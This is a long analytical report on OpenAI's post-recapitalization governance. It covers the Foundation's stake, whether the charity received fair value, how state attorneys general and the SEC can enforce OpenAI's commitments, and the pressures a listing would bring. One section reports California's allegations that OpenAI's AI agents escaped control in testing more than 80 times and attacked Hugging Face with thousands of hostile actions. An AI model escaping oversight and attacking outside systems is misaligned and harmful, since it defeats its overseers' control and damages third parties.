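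A better reply is that the charity can hold its shares for decades, because it has no quarterly targets and no investors who can withdraw their money. If a two-month delay pushed all of OpenAI's future profits back by two months, and investors wanted a 10% annual return, the company would lose about 1.6% of its value and the Foundation would lose about $2.2 billion. The delay would pay for itself if it cut the chance of an accident that destroyed a third of the company's value by five percentage points. This estimate leaves out customers who switch permanently to a rival, which could make a delay much more expensive. It also leaves out the harm an accident does to everyone else, which a charity for all of humanity should count even though it mostly doesn't affect the share price.

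The comparison with the 2025 grants also overstates the Foundation's vulnerability. Its equity could have fallen by 82% from its value at the end of 2025 and still covered the $25 billion pledge, so an ordinary fall in the share price need not cancel any planned grants. The stake therefore gives the directors little good reason to hurry a release, though a $14 billion loss would still be unpleasant to explain. Directors who also sit on the company's board would have to answer for the company's results too.

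### What a listing would change

At present, the value of the Foundation's stake becomes clear only when OpenAI raises money or investors trade large blocks of shares privately. Once the shares are listed on an exchange, their price will update every few seconds. If the committee halted a release, reporters could calculate the Foundation's loss the same day. The economic effect of the decision would be the same as before the listing, but directors would find it harder to ignore.

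A listing would also make it much easier for the Foundation to sell its shares, although not immediately. The banks that manage an IPO usually make existing shareholders agree not to sell for about six months. After that, SEC rules limit how much anyone who controls the company can sell without registering the sale. The limit for any three months is 1% of the company's shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. At a $1 trillion valuation, 1% is $10 billion. At 1% every three months, the Foundation would need a little over five years to sell a 21% stake.

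Inside information may be a bigger obstacle to selling shares. The Foundation's directors would often know about a dangerous test result or a coming delay before the public did, and the law forbids trading on such knowledge. Sellers usually handle this with a plan that sets the dates and amounts of sales in advance, made when they have no important inside information. The Foundation might struggle to find such a time because the committee reviews unreleased models all year.

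Selling new shares in the IPO would reduce the Foundation's percentage stake again, but not necessarily the value of that stake. If the company sells the shares at a fair price, the Foundation would own a smaller part of a company with more cash.

### Whether the Foundation should sell

EyesOnOpenAI planned to press the Foundation to diversify in case the AI bubble bursts, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A charity with almost all its assets in one company is taking a large risk. If one of OpenAI's models caused a disaster, the Foundation's money for AI resilience would shrink just when people needed it most.

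Most states' laws on charitable funds also require charities to diversify their investments unless special circumstances justify not doing so. A charity that controls a company can often argue that it would lose control by selling its shares. The Foundation has little basis for this argument, because its power to appoint directors does not depend on its ordinary shares.

Selling shares would reduce the Foundation's voting power on other matters, such as mergers, where a 22% holder has a lot of influence. Because the Foundation has vetoes, the lost votes would matter mainly when it wanted a proposal to pass, or if its shares turn out to count in votes to remove directors.

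Selling shares would have mixed effects on the Foundation's judgment. If it sold half its shares, a 10% fall in the price would cost it half as much. While it was selling, however, bad news before a sale would leave it with less money, so it would have a new reason to care about short-term price falls that a long-term holder could ignore. For example, if it planned to sell $10 billion of stock in March, it would have a reason to hope that nobody halted a model in February.

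The Foundation could make matters worse by selling everything except the warrant. Its only remaining financial interest in OpenAI would be a right that pays off if the share price rises more than tenfold. The Foundation would gain from such a rise and lose little if OpenAI failed, which is a poor incentive for an organization that oversees safety. If it sells most of its shares, it should try to sell or cancel the warrant too.

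There is also a serious argument for the Foundation keeping its shares. OpenAI's founders wanted the public to share in the wealth that AGI might create, and the Foundation's stake is now the main legal means of doing that. If the Foundation sold at a $1 trillion valuation and OpenAI later reached $10 trillion, private investors would get most of the gain.

A partial sale would keep most of this potential gain. The Foundation's stake is worth close to $200 billion, so it could raise the $25 billion it has pledged by selling about an eighth of its shares. It could sell them on a fixed schedule and put the proceeds in ordinary investments. Its planned grants would then no longer depend on OpenAI's share price, and the directors could halt a model without putting those grants at risk. This seems better than selling everything or keeping everything, though the schedule would have to be slow enough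 that no single sale mattered much.

### Whether the charity got a fair price

In the recapitalization, the charity gave up its right to profits above the old caps in return for its 26% stake and the warrant. Critics think it received far too little. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had already urged the two attorneys general to reject a plan for a $100 billion stake.

The harshest criticism came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He put the charity's loss at more than $250 billion and saw a plausible case for over $500 billion. He cited the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps reached only about $272 billion. If investors could collect no more than that, everything beyond it belonged to the charity. The table compares the two arrangements, excluding the warrant and the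 charity's small earlier shareholding.

| Total profits eventually paid out | Charity's share with a $272 billion cap | Charity's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The charity does better under the new terms if OpenAI has only moderate success, and much worse if it becomes as profitable as its founders hoped. Greg Brockman had promised that in that case "all but a fraction is returned to the world". The warrant would recover part of the difference, but only after the share price rises more than tenfold.

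The same estimate suggests that the charity's old claim was already worth more than what the charity received for it. If investors could never collect more than $272 billion, their claims would have been worth at most that much, and the charity's claim on a company worth $500 billion would have been worth at least $228 billion. The $167 billion in the tax filing is well below that, even though it includes the rights to more shares.

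This calculation has two weak points. First, Levine's estimate was about a year old by the time of the recapitalization, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI never disclosed the details of the latest caps. Later investors would have raised the total. If the caps had totaled $600 billion, the charity would have been better off with 26% unless profits passed about $810 billion. Second, the $500 billion valuation may have depended on investors expecting the caps to be removed. A reader replied to Mowshowitz that without a normal structure, all of OpenAI would have been worth less than the 26% stake. OpenAI's lawyers had told California's attorney general that many potential investors declined to invest because of its governance.

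Mowshowitz has a good answer to the fundraising argument: OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors while keeping the caps on money it had already received. Instead, earlier investors, including Microsoft, gained a claim to unlimited profits. Microsoft made concessions in return, such as giving up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, but it is less clear what the charity got from the other early investors.

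Mowshowitz also suspects that Microsoft received extra shares. Microsoft held 32.5% before recent funding rounds. If that figure excluded the Foundation's share, giving the Foundation 26% should have reduced Microsoft's stake to about 24%, but Microsoft ended up with 27%. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI and Microsoft did not say that the earlier figure excluded the Foundation. Still, Mowshowitz was fairly happy with the Foundation's powers over safety, and thought they would matter more than the money if the Foundation used them well.

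People with access to confidential figures examined the deal. The Delaware Department of Justice listed fair financial treatment of the charity as one of three aims of its review, and it hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser. Moelis's analysts and lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman supported the state in its talks with OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). OpenAI says that independent financial advisers also counseled the charity's board, which approved the terms unanimously.

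The unanimous vote is weak evidence that the Foundation got a fair stake, since most of those directors were also going to run the new company. Delaware's review is better evidence, because its attorney general could go to court and had a bank to check the numbers, and the stake grew during the negotiations. Not For Private Gain compares the final 26% with a reported January 2025 proposal of about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company.

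Aguilar and Bracy object that no independent appraiser confirmed that the charity received fair value. Their objection is consistent with Delaware's account, because a bank can advise a state in negotiations without issuing a formal appraisal. Neither Moelis's analysis nor that of OpenAI's own advisers appears to be public. The charity probably gave up more than it received, at least if the company had a real chance of making the enormous profits its leaders talked about. Outsiders would need the final caps and the terms of the warrant to estimate the shortfall with much confidence.

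The dispute could also cost people who buy shares in an IPO. Aguilar and Bracy warn that a court or regulator could require OpenAI to give the Foundation more equity. If the company issued enough new shares to raise the Foundation's stake from 22% to 30%, every other shareholder's stake would shrink by about a tenth. Such a requirement seems unlikely while the two attorneys general stand by the terms they accepted, but OpenAI should describe the risk in its public Form S-1.

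## How state attorneys general and the SEC can hold OpenAI to its terms

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue OpenAI if it neglects its mission. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can make OpenAI tell investors how its structure might cost them money, but it has no power to decide whether that structure serves humanity. California sued in November 2026, accusing the Foundation and the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Because the state relied on consumer protection and nuisance law, the court may never rule on the promises OpenAI made in October 2025.

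### Why the public cannot sue

Shareholders can sue if a business's directors misuse its money. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too hard to identify to have a claim of their own. State law instead gives the attorney general the job of holding a charity's directors to account. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

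California also supervises the Foundation, because its law covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there. In a petition about OpenAI, the San Francisco Foundation cited a 1967 California ruling that a charity must use all its assets for charitable purposes, and a 1999 ruling that the attorney general must make sure it does.

A few private people can also sue. A charity's directors usually can, and a donor who attached conditions to a gift may be able to enforce them. California's attorney general can also let a private person sue in the state's name, known as relator status. None of this helps an ordinary ChatGPT user, who can complain to the attorney general but cannot make the attorney general act.

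### What OpenAI promised California

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General contains several terms that help the state check on OpenAI and enforce its promises.

| Term | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to any of four changes | The attorney general has no veto |
| Meetings | Senior company staff must be available every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year | The meetings are private |
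| Experts | The Foundation pays the reasonable cost of the state's outside experts | They may review only material transactions that require notice |
| Public reports | The company must report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | The memorandum sets no date and few requirements for the content |
| Disputes | San Francisco's Superior Court hears them | There is no fixed penalty for a breach |
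| Termination | Both sides must agree in writing | No court has to approve |

The four changes are a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, an amendment that removes or materially reduces the Class N rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. An IPO is not on the list, so the Foundation would apparently not have to give notice of one that involved none of these changes, though the attorney general would surely know about the plan anyway.

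Deleting the safety clause may not require notice either, because the clause governs how directors make decisions and the memorandum mentions only changes to the mission. Deleting the clause would probably still break the memorandum, since OpenAI promised that the certificate would contain one, but the state might learn of the change only afterward.

The 21 days begin when the attorney general has received all the material facts, so a vague notice does not start the period. Three weeks is still very short for a complicated deal, given that Delaware took more than a year to review the recapitalization.

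Only the Foundation and the attorney general are parties to the memorandum, presumably because the company did not exist until the next day. If the company failed to publish its annual report, California would have to claim that the Foundation had not made the company comply. The Foundation would struggle to argue that it lacked the power to do so, since it can replace the company's whole board.

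The memorandum has no expiry date, and OpenAI cannot withdraw from it unilaterally. But a friendlier attorney general could release OpenAI by signing a letter, and the memorandum does not require the state to announce the release or get a judge's approval.

California also based its decision not to object to the recapitalization on the information OpenAI supplied, on the condition that OpenAI had left out no facts material to the review. If OpenAI withheld a material fact, the state could argue that it is now free to object.

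EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that had pressed California to intervene, made this argument in a May 2026 letter to Attorney General Rob Bonta (described in Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). It asked him to revisit the agreement because evidence in Musk's lawsuit suggested that OpenAI had withheld facts. It said text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives raised the question of whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board. It also wanted an independent valuation of the charity's assets before any IPO.

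The messages might be embarrassing but not material to the state's review, and outsiders do not know what OpenAI gave the state. Even if the coalition is right, a judge would probably not undo the recapitalization after investors relied on it to commit $122 billion. A judge could more easily order more shares for the Foundation or more directors who serve only on its board.

### Delaware's terms and its courts

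The Delaware statement contains nearly the same promises. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) compares the two documents paragraph by paragraph and finds the 21 days' notice, the regular meetings and the annual reports in both. Only California's version requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state and give notice before moving them.

California's and Delaware's terms differ more in legal form than in content. California has an agreement that both sides signed, so it can simply claim that OpenAI broke a promise. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement that she did not object to the deal, subject to certain conditions. If OpenAI broke one, she or her successor could argue that the statement no longer protected the deal, or that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties under Delaware law. Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court, would be a natural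 place to decide the second claim, because the Foundation and the company are both Delaware corporations.

In either state, an attorney general who opposed a change would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop the change or a judge to block it temporarily. After a full hearing, the judge could forbid the change or order OpenAI to keep a promise. In a serious case, the attorney general could also ask the judge to remove the Foundation's directors or make them repay what the charity had lost.

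The attorney general would have to prove the change was unlawful, which is harder than showing it was unwise. Suppose the Foundation agreed to let its Class N stock expire after ten years in return for $50 billion in extra shares. Its directors would argue that the money would do more for humanity than the votes. An attorney general who thought this was a terrible deal could still lose if the directors had studied it carefully and had no personal stake in it.

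### California's investigation and lawsuit

California remained interested in OpenAI after the recapitalization. In June 2026 the attorney general's office refused to give *WIRED* its recent communications with OpenAI, citing laws that protect investigative and certain other files, according to *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July that the office had then confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI that it was conducting an investigation, but they did not say what it was about.

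In August Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach. At the end of September his office served a subpoena, a legal demand for documents (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November his office sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but the state alleges that it did neither adequately. OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state calls the danger from such tests a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms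 the community at large.

These claims are easier to prove than a breach of the safety clause. California only has to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading or that its tests endangered the public, not what any director was thinking. The state still makes accusations about motive. In a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". Thirteen months earlier, he had said that the concessions he secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). If the case produces internal emails that support the accusation in the newsletter, the state could use them in a later claim about the mission.

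California wants an injunction, a court order to change how OpenAI behaves, and wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, each defendant would owe $200,000. Counting each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face would raise that to $44 million. If a million Californians had each received a misleading assurance, counting those would raise it to $2.5 billion. For a company of this size, the injunction could easily matter more than the penalties.

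The Foundation is an awkward defendant because any penalty it paid would come from the charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect. Including it still makes sense if the state wants an order that binds both boards, or wants to find out what the Safety and Security Committee knew.

The dispute over the subpoena also raises doubts about the memorandum, which already obliged OpenAI to give the attorney general timely information about its operations. California alleges that OpenAI responded to the subpoena with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, though OpenAI may have had security reasons for some of the redactions. If the state could not get the documents even with a subpoena, the memorandum has so far done little to secure its access to information.

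The public has received even less. OpenAI had not published its first annual report on the mission when Not For Private Gain reviewed its record in September 2026, and it is not known to have done so since. The group expected the report soon after the recapitalization's first anniversary on 28 October. OpenAI could argue that the requirement to report "at least annually" gives it until the end of the calendar year, but that would be a generous reading.

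The same review shows how much depends on the attorneys general. Of 20 commitments, Not For Private Gain rated only five as clearly kept. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight others, mostly because nobody outside the company could tell whether it was. It rated three as potentially noncompliant and four as partly met or undecided. OpenAI has since met one of those four by appointing Christiano.

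Attorneys general in other states have no authority over the Foundation as a charity, but they can enforce their own consumer laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI's user safety, data practices and child protection.

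### What Musk's lawsuit achieved

Musk's lawsuit shows how hard it is for a private person to enforce a charity's mission. As a founder and major early donor, he had a better claim to be heard than almost anyone else outside OpenAI. He accused OpenAI of straying from its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to an Associated Press story carried by AM 870 The Answer.

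The ruling therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. An appeal would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court could decide that question. Musk's delay does not bind the attorneys general, and California generally gives its attorney general ten years to bring claims over charitable assets. Both states filed papers in Musk's case, according to Law360's list of documents, but neither had joined him in pursuing it.

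Although the lawsuit failed, the trial was useful to people who want to hold OpenAI to its terms. It produced Kolter's testimony about the two delays the committee had requested, and the text messages in EyesOnOpenAI's letter. OpenAI has not yet published its annual report, so the public has learned more about the Foundation's oversight from the trial.

### What the SEC can require

The SEC lets investors buy shares in a risky or badly governed company if the company tells them the truth. A company cannot complete its IPO until its registration takes effect, and the SEC can stop the sale if the Form S-1 is misleading or incomplete. It cannot stop OpenAI's IPO on the grounds that a charity controls the company or that its models are dangerous.

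The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) objects to this principle, arguing that a company should not warn of catastrophe and then sell shares before any public authority can evaluate the danger or stop deployment. The objection is fair about securities law, since a frank warning can satisfy the SEC without making anyone safer. But it overlooks the states: California is already asking a judge for an injunction, although that is a slow way to stop a dangerous model.

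Aguilar and Bracy announced in July 2026 that EyesOnOpenAI had written to the SEC about the IPO. Their article and a summary of it, 中财网's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), set out the risks they think investors should know about:

- The Foundation can sell its ordinary shares and still control the board.
- The certificate does not define the "safety and security" decisions on which the mission comes first.
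- California's approval was conditional, and the state is investigating.
- A court might order the company to give the Foundation more shares.
- OpenAI has public-benefit obligations that its competitors do not have.

The last point is too broad, because Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The others are real risks, and OpenAI could hardly leave them out of an honest Form S-1.

The coalition wants the SEC to "pause or condition" the IPO until OpenAI discloses all of this. The SEC could do that by refusing to let an incomplete registration statement take effect, but it could not require a change to the Foundation's board as a condition of approval. OpenAI itself has since postponed the listing, so a pause is less urgent, but the company still has to write the registration statement.

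The SEC is not known to have replied. It normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after the registration takes effect, so outsiders may eventually see whether its staff asked about the same risks, but anyone who buys shares on the first day would have to do so without that information.

Ten state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, had sent the SEC a different complaint in May because they were worried about business between OpenAI and companies in which Altman had invested, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They called state pension funds likely "forced buyers", because index funds and other pooled investments would include OpenAI whether or not pension managers liked OpenAI's leadership. SEC rules already require companies to disclose most transactions above $120,000 in which a director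 or executive has a material interest, so this should be one of the easier requests to satisfy.

The SEC may loosen its disclosure rules before OpenAI lists. Its proposals, part of an effort to "Make IPOs Great Again", would require less disclosure from higher-valued IPOs, and Aguilar and Bracy object to them. Looser rules would probably not let OpenAI hide the Class N stock, because a document that omitted who appoints the board would be misleading under almost any rules. They could have more effect on details that a company would prefer to summarize.

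Those details include documents that OpenAI has so far kept private. When a company goes public, its Form S-1 must normally include its certificate of incorporation, the terms of significant warrants and its most important contracts outside ordinary business. The Foundation's warrant would very likely have to be included, and the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right probably would too. OpenAI could ask to black out sensitive passages. Even so, an IPO might reveal more about the Foundation's powers than the annual report that OpenAI must give the public.

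### A disputed release after the listing

Suppose OpenAI lists in 2027 and releases a powerful model in March 2028, and in April criminals use it to shut down several hospitals. California finds emails in which executives urged the board to approve the model before the quarter ended, and alleges that the directors released it for commercial reasons. Florida makes a similar accusation in its current suit over ChatGPT. Its attorney general says OpenAI put "speed to market and commercial gain" before users' safety.

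The Foundation could act fastest, but the state might have to step in because most of the people deciding for the Foundation would have approved the original release.

California would probably begin with another consumer protection claim if OpenAI had told the public that the model was safe. The memorandum would be harder to use, because OpenAI promised there that its certificate would contain the safety clause, and that would still be true after directors had ignored the clause. The state could reply that a promise to have a rule is worthless without a promise to follow it. A judge might well agree, but the argument would be new.

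The attorneys general of both states could also sue the Foundation's directors for failing to supervise the company. They would have to show that the directors knew about the danger or had badly neglected their duty to find out. Shareholders who thought the board had broken the clause could try to sue, and the hospitals could seek compensation for their losses.

The SEC could investigate what OpenAI had told investors, but it could not order the company to withdraw the model. A listed company must report important lawsuits in its regular filings, including cases it knows a government is planning. It may leave out a case that is mainly about damages if the amount is below 10% of its current assets. If the $130 billion reportedly on OpenAI's balance sheet were all current assets, that cutoff would be $13 billion. The exception would not cover a suit for an injunction against OpenAI's main product,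 so the company would have to disclose it.

OpenAI would not automatically have to publish the emails or the committee's objections. US securities law forbids misleading half-truths, but it does not require companies to disclose everything investors would like to know. If OpenAI had told investors that its directors consider only the mission on safety, emails about the quarter's revenue could show that the statement was false. Investors could then sue for their losses, and the SEC could seek a penalty. A vaguer statement, such as a general commitment to safety, would be much harder to challenge.

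If the company was worth $1 trillion and the news cut its share price by 10%, its owners would lose $100 billion in total. The breakdown of that loss below assumes that the company sold new shares in the IPO equal to 5% of the total, and that nobody has bought or sold shares since.

| Holder | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $21 billion |
| Microsoft | $22 billion |
| Current and former employees, other investors | $38 billion |
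| Buyers of new shares in March 2026 | $14 billion |
| Buyers in the IPO | $5 billion |

People who bought shares in the IPO might recover some of their money if the Form S-1 misled them, and they would not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive them. OpenAI would pay any settlement, so its shareholders at the time, including the Foundation, would bear the cost. If the form clearly warned that OpenAI might release a model too early and face a state lawsuit, the buyers would probably recover nothing if that happened.

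The Foundation's $21 billion would come out of money for future grants. California would have sued on the public's behalf, but a charity that exists for the public would bear about a fifth of the fall in value. Instead of large penalties, the state could ask for changes to how OpenAI approves models, which could reduce that harm. It could also ask the court to make responsible directors pay personally, though insurance often covers directors and few could pay more than a tiny part of such a loss.

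## How public investors could press for returns

Public shareholders will not be able to choose OpenAI's directors, but they will be able to sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay its staff. This would matter more at OpenAI than at most companies because it spends more than twice what it takes in.

### How much money OpenAI needs

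OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the growth to demand for newer models and business products. Aggressive price cuts also helped, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Annualized revenue, which projects a recent month's sales over a full year, was roughly $50 billion at the end of September.

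OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, though the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to about $1.09. The adjusted figure excludes the $2.6 billion cost of shares given to employees, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding that cost brings the loss to $13.5 billion, which matches the operating loss that *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) cites from the *Financial Times*.

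The company expects to need outside money for years. In a July presentation, it forecast that it would spend $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). It expects $45 billion of that shortfall in 2026 and the other $233 billion over the following four years. After using the $130 billion reportedly on its balance sheet, it would still have to raise roughly $100 billion. The forecast also assumes that revenue will grow about 77% a year, from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If growth falls short, OpenAI will have to raise more or spend less.

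OpenAI could find it difficult to spend less. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion in OpenAI's signed computing contracts, about three quarters of it with Oracle and Microsoft. This total includes maximum amounts that OpenAI may never use. Most of these contracts have no publicly disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI could avoid paying.

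OpenAI's spending plans have also grown. In February it told investors to expect about $600 billion of computing costs by 2030. By July the projection was $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). The presentation that Stan describes put the cost at $856 billion, which may include infrastructure that the earlier figures left out.

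Partners are financing much of the construction, which helps explain why the forecast cash shortfall fell even as planned spending rose. In August, for example, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia would back the first phase of an Ohio data center project for OpenAI with up to $105 billion (*Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). OpenAI therefore depends on the confidence of its suppliers as well as its shareholders.

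### Pressure without votes

Public shareholders can put pressure on a company in five main ways. Class N stock blocks only part of one of them.

| Source of pressure | What Class N stock blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The price of new shares | Nothing | Investors can pay less or refuse to buy |
| Employees' stock pay | Nothing | Staff can ask for more shares or leave |
| Quarterly results | Nothing | Investors can sell when a delay hurts revenue |
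| Activist funds | Electing their own directors | Public campaigns and attempts to remove directors |
| Securities suits | Nothing | Investors can sue if the company misled them |

Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and sells $100 billion of new stock. The buyers would get 9.1% of the company, and the Foundation's stake would shrink from 22% to 20%. If the share price had just fallen 30% after the board halted an important model, the same $100 billion would buy 12.5%, and the Foundation's stake would shrink to about 19.3%.

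That is acceptable if it avoids a serious accident. The bigger danger is that investors might refuse to buy shares at any reasonable price when a large computing bill is due. A company with several years of cash can wait for the share price to recover, so directors' freedom to make an unpopular decision depends partly on how much money the company raised beforehand.

Employees feel a price fall more directly. OpenAI's stock pay of $2.6 billion in the third quarter equaled about a quarter of its revenue. After a 30% fall, the company would have to issue about 43% more shares to deliver the same pay, or risk losing people to rivals. The staff's threat to leave in 2023 showed how much power they have over the board. But a listing could also make some employees more independent, because people who can regularly sell shares depend less on the company's next valuation. They might find it easier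 to resign over a safety problem, so the net effect is hard to predict.

Quarterly results could influence decisions that never reach the board. Suppose analysts expect a new model to bring in $1 billion a month from the start of November, but OpenAI holds it until January for testing. Revenue for the quarter would be $2 billion below their forecasts. Managers expecting this shortfall would have a reason to shorten the testing and release the model in December. OpenAI could reduce this temptation by not announcing release dates or forecasting revenue, since US law requires a listed company to publish its results but not to predict them.

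An activist fund buys a small part of a company and campaigns for changes that it thinks will raise the share price. It usually has influence because it can threaten to put its own candidates on the board. That threat would not work at OpenAI, because the Foundation would outvote everyone else and the shareholders' power to remove directors is hard to use. Even a 1% stake in a trillion-dollar company would cost $10 billion, more than many such funds manage in total. A fund could still publish open letters or try to persuade Microsoft. It would probably have the most success on ordinary business questions, such as advertising, where directors may legally weigh shareholders' returns.

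Lawyers often sue on behalf of shareholders after a sharp price fall, but a costly safety decision would not give them a case unless the company had also misled investors. Suppose executives say in October that a model will come out in November, when they know that the Safety and Security Committee intends to halt it. People who bought shares after hearing this could sue once the halt became public. The threat of such suits might make the company more honest about safety, or might just make executives say less.

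### Whether a listing would weaken the mission

The case that a listing would weaken OpenAI's mission rests on four claims:

1. Some decisions that serve the mission will lower the share price.
2. A lower share price will hurt the company in ways its directors and managers care about.
3. To avoid that harm, they will sometimes give up a decision that serves the mission.
4. This will happen more often if OpenAI is listed than if it stays private.

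Safety decisions will surely cost money sometimes, because a halted model earns nothing and customers may switch to a rival. But investors do not always want a company to move faster. The *Financial Times* found that potential investors worried about how quickly OpenAI was spending its cash, according to Landymore. If shareholders persuaded OpenAI to build fewer data centers, they might slow the development of dangerous models, whatever their motive.

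OpenAI needs about $100 billion more, so a lower share price would be a real problem. It is less certain that directors would give way to market pressure. Because of the safety clause, they would probably see that pressure as a concern about funding the mission, which is harder to dismiss than a complaint about the share price.

OpenAI has already changed course on advertising without any public shareholders to press for it. Altman had called ads in a chatbot "unsettling" and a "last resort", but ChatGPT began showing them in February 2026, as Landymore (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. By August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

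A defender of the listing could therefore reply that private investors already press for returns, and the autumn funding round supports this. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave investors until Friday, 30 October, to commit, and that some chose to put in less than planned. AI-linked shares fell sharply that day, after a week in which investors had questioned the returns on data centers. A financial adviser later described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors to complete the round (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

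Some of OpenAI's private backers have public shareholders of their own. SoftBank's shares fell as much as 13% when news broke in June that OpenAI might delay its IPO, Dina reported. SoftBank expected at the time to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, so its shareholders had a reason to want a listing soon.

This reply is strong on the question of capital. A private company that needs $20 billion from a few investors may have less bargaining power than a listed one, because each investor can negotiate terms. An IPO could also relieve the pressure for a while. If OpenAI raised as much as the $81 billion Anthropic raised in November, the sale would cover most of its expected shortfall.

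The reply is weaker on timing. Private investors set a new price for OpenAI every few months, and the company can delay a funding round after a bad month, but once listed it would have no such control over when the market reacts. Some of the present pressure also seems to come from the planned listing, judging by Brockman's December memo to employees about near-term revenue.

Another reply is that public reporting would reveal more about OpenAI's finances. Potential investors have complained about how little they can learn about them. In October it emerged that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, about $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Differences in how AI companies count sales through partners may explain part of the gap, but regular published accounts would make such surprises less likely. Anthropic's IPO filings set out when it can cancel its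 computing contracts, according to AIStockWire. The same information about OpenAI would help outsiders judge how badly a delayed model could hurt its finances.

Disclosure would make the pressure easier to see but would not remove it. Analysts would use the published accounts to criticize a slow quarter, and the accounts might omit a worrying safety test that cost the company nothing. Disclosure would mainly help people outside the company, such as the attorneys general, who could ask why OpenAI shortened its testing in a quarter when revenue was below target.

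Finally, dispersed shareholders might have less influence over the board than a few large backers. Thousands of small investors cannot easily act together, whereas Microsoft owns about 23% of the company and supplies much of its computing power. In 2023 Microsoft helped bring Altman back, although it had no vote on the charity's board. If small investors gradually replaced such backers, fewer investors could threaten the board privately.

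An IPO of new shares would leave existing investors in place. Microsoft would keep its stake and its contracts, and public shareholders would add to the pressure for returns. Even if the large backers later sold, small investors could still push the share price down by individually deciding to sell, without having to organize.

These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. A listing would probably make managers judge delays over a shorter period and give employees a daily reason to think about the share price. It would change OpenAI's dependence on investors much less, because that dependence comes from its spending. The decisions most at risk are probably those made below the board, such as how long to test a model. The Foundation's right to appoint directors affects these decisions only indirectly, and the safety clause may not cover them at all.

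### Why OpenAI postponed the listing

In his *Fortune* interview, recorded on 11 September, Altman presented OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 as putting safety first. He also said the company did not feel pressure to go public (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

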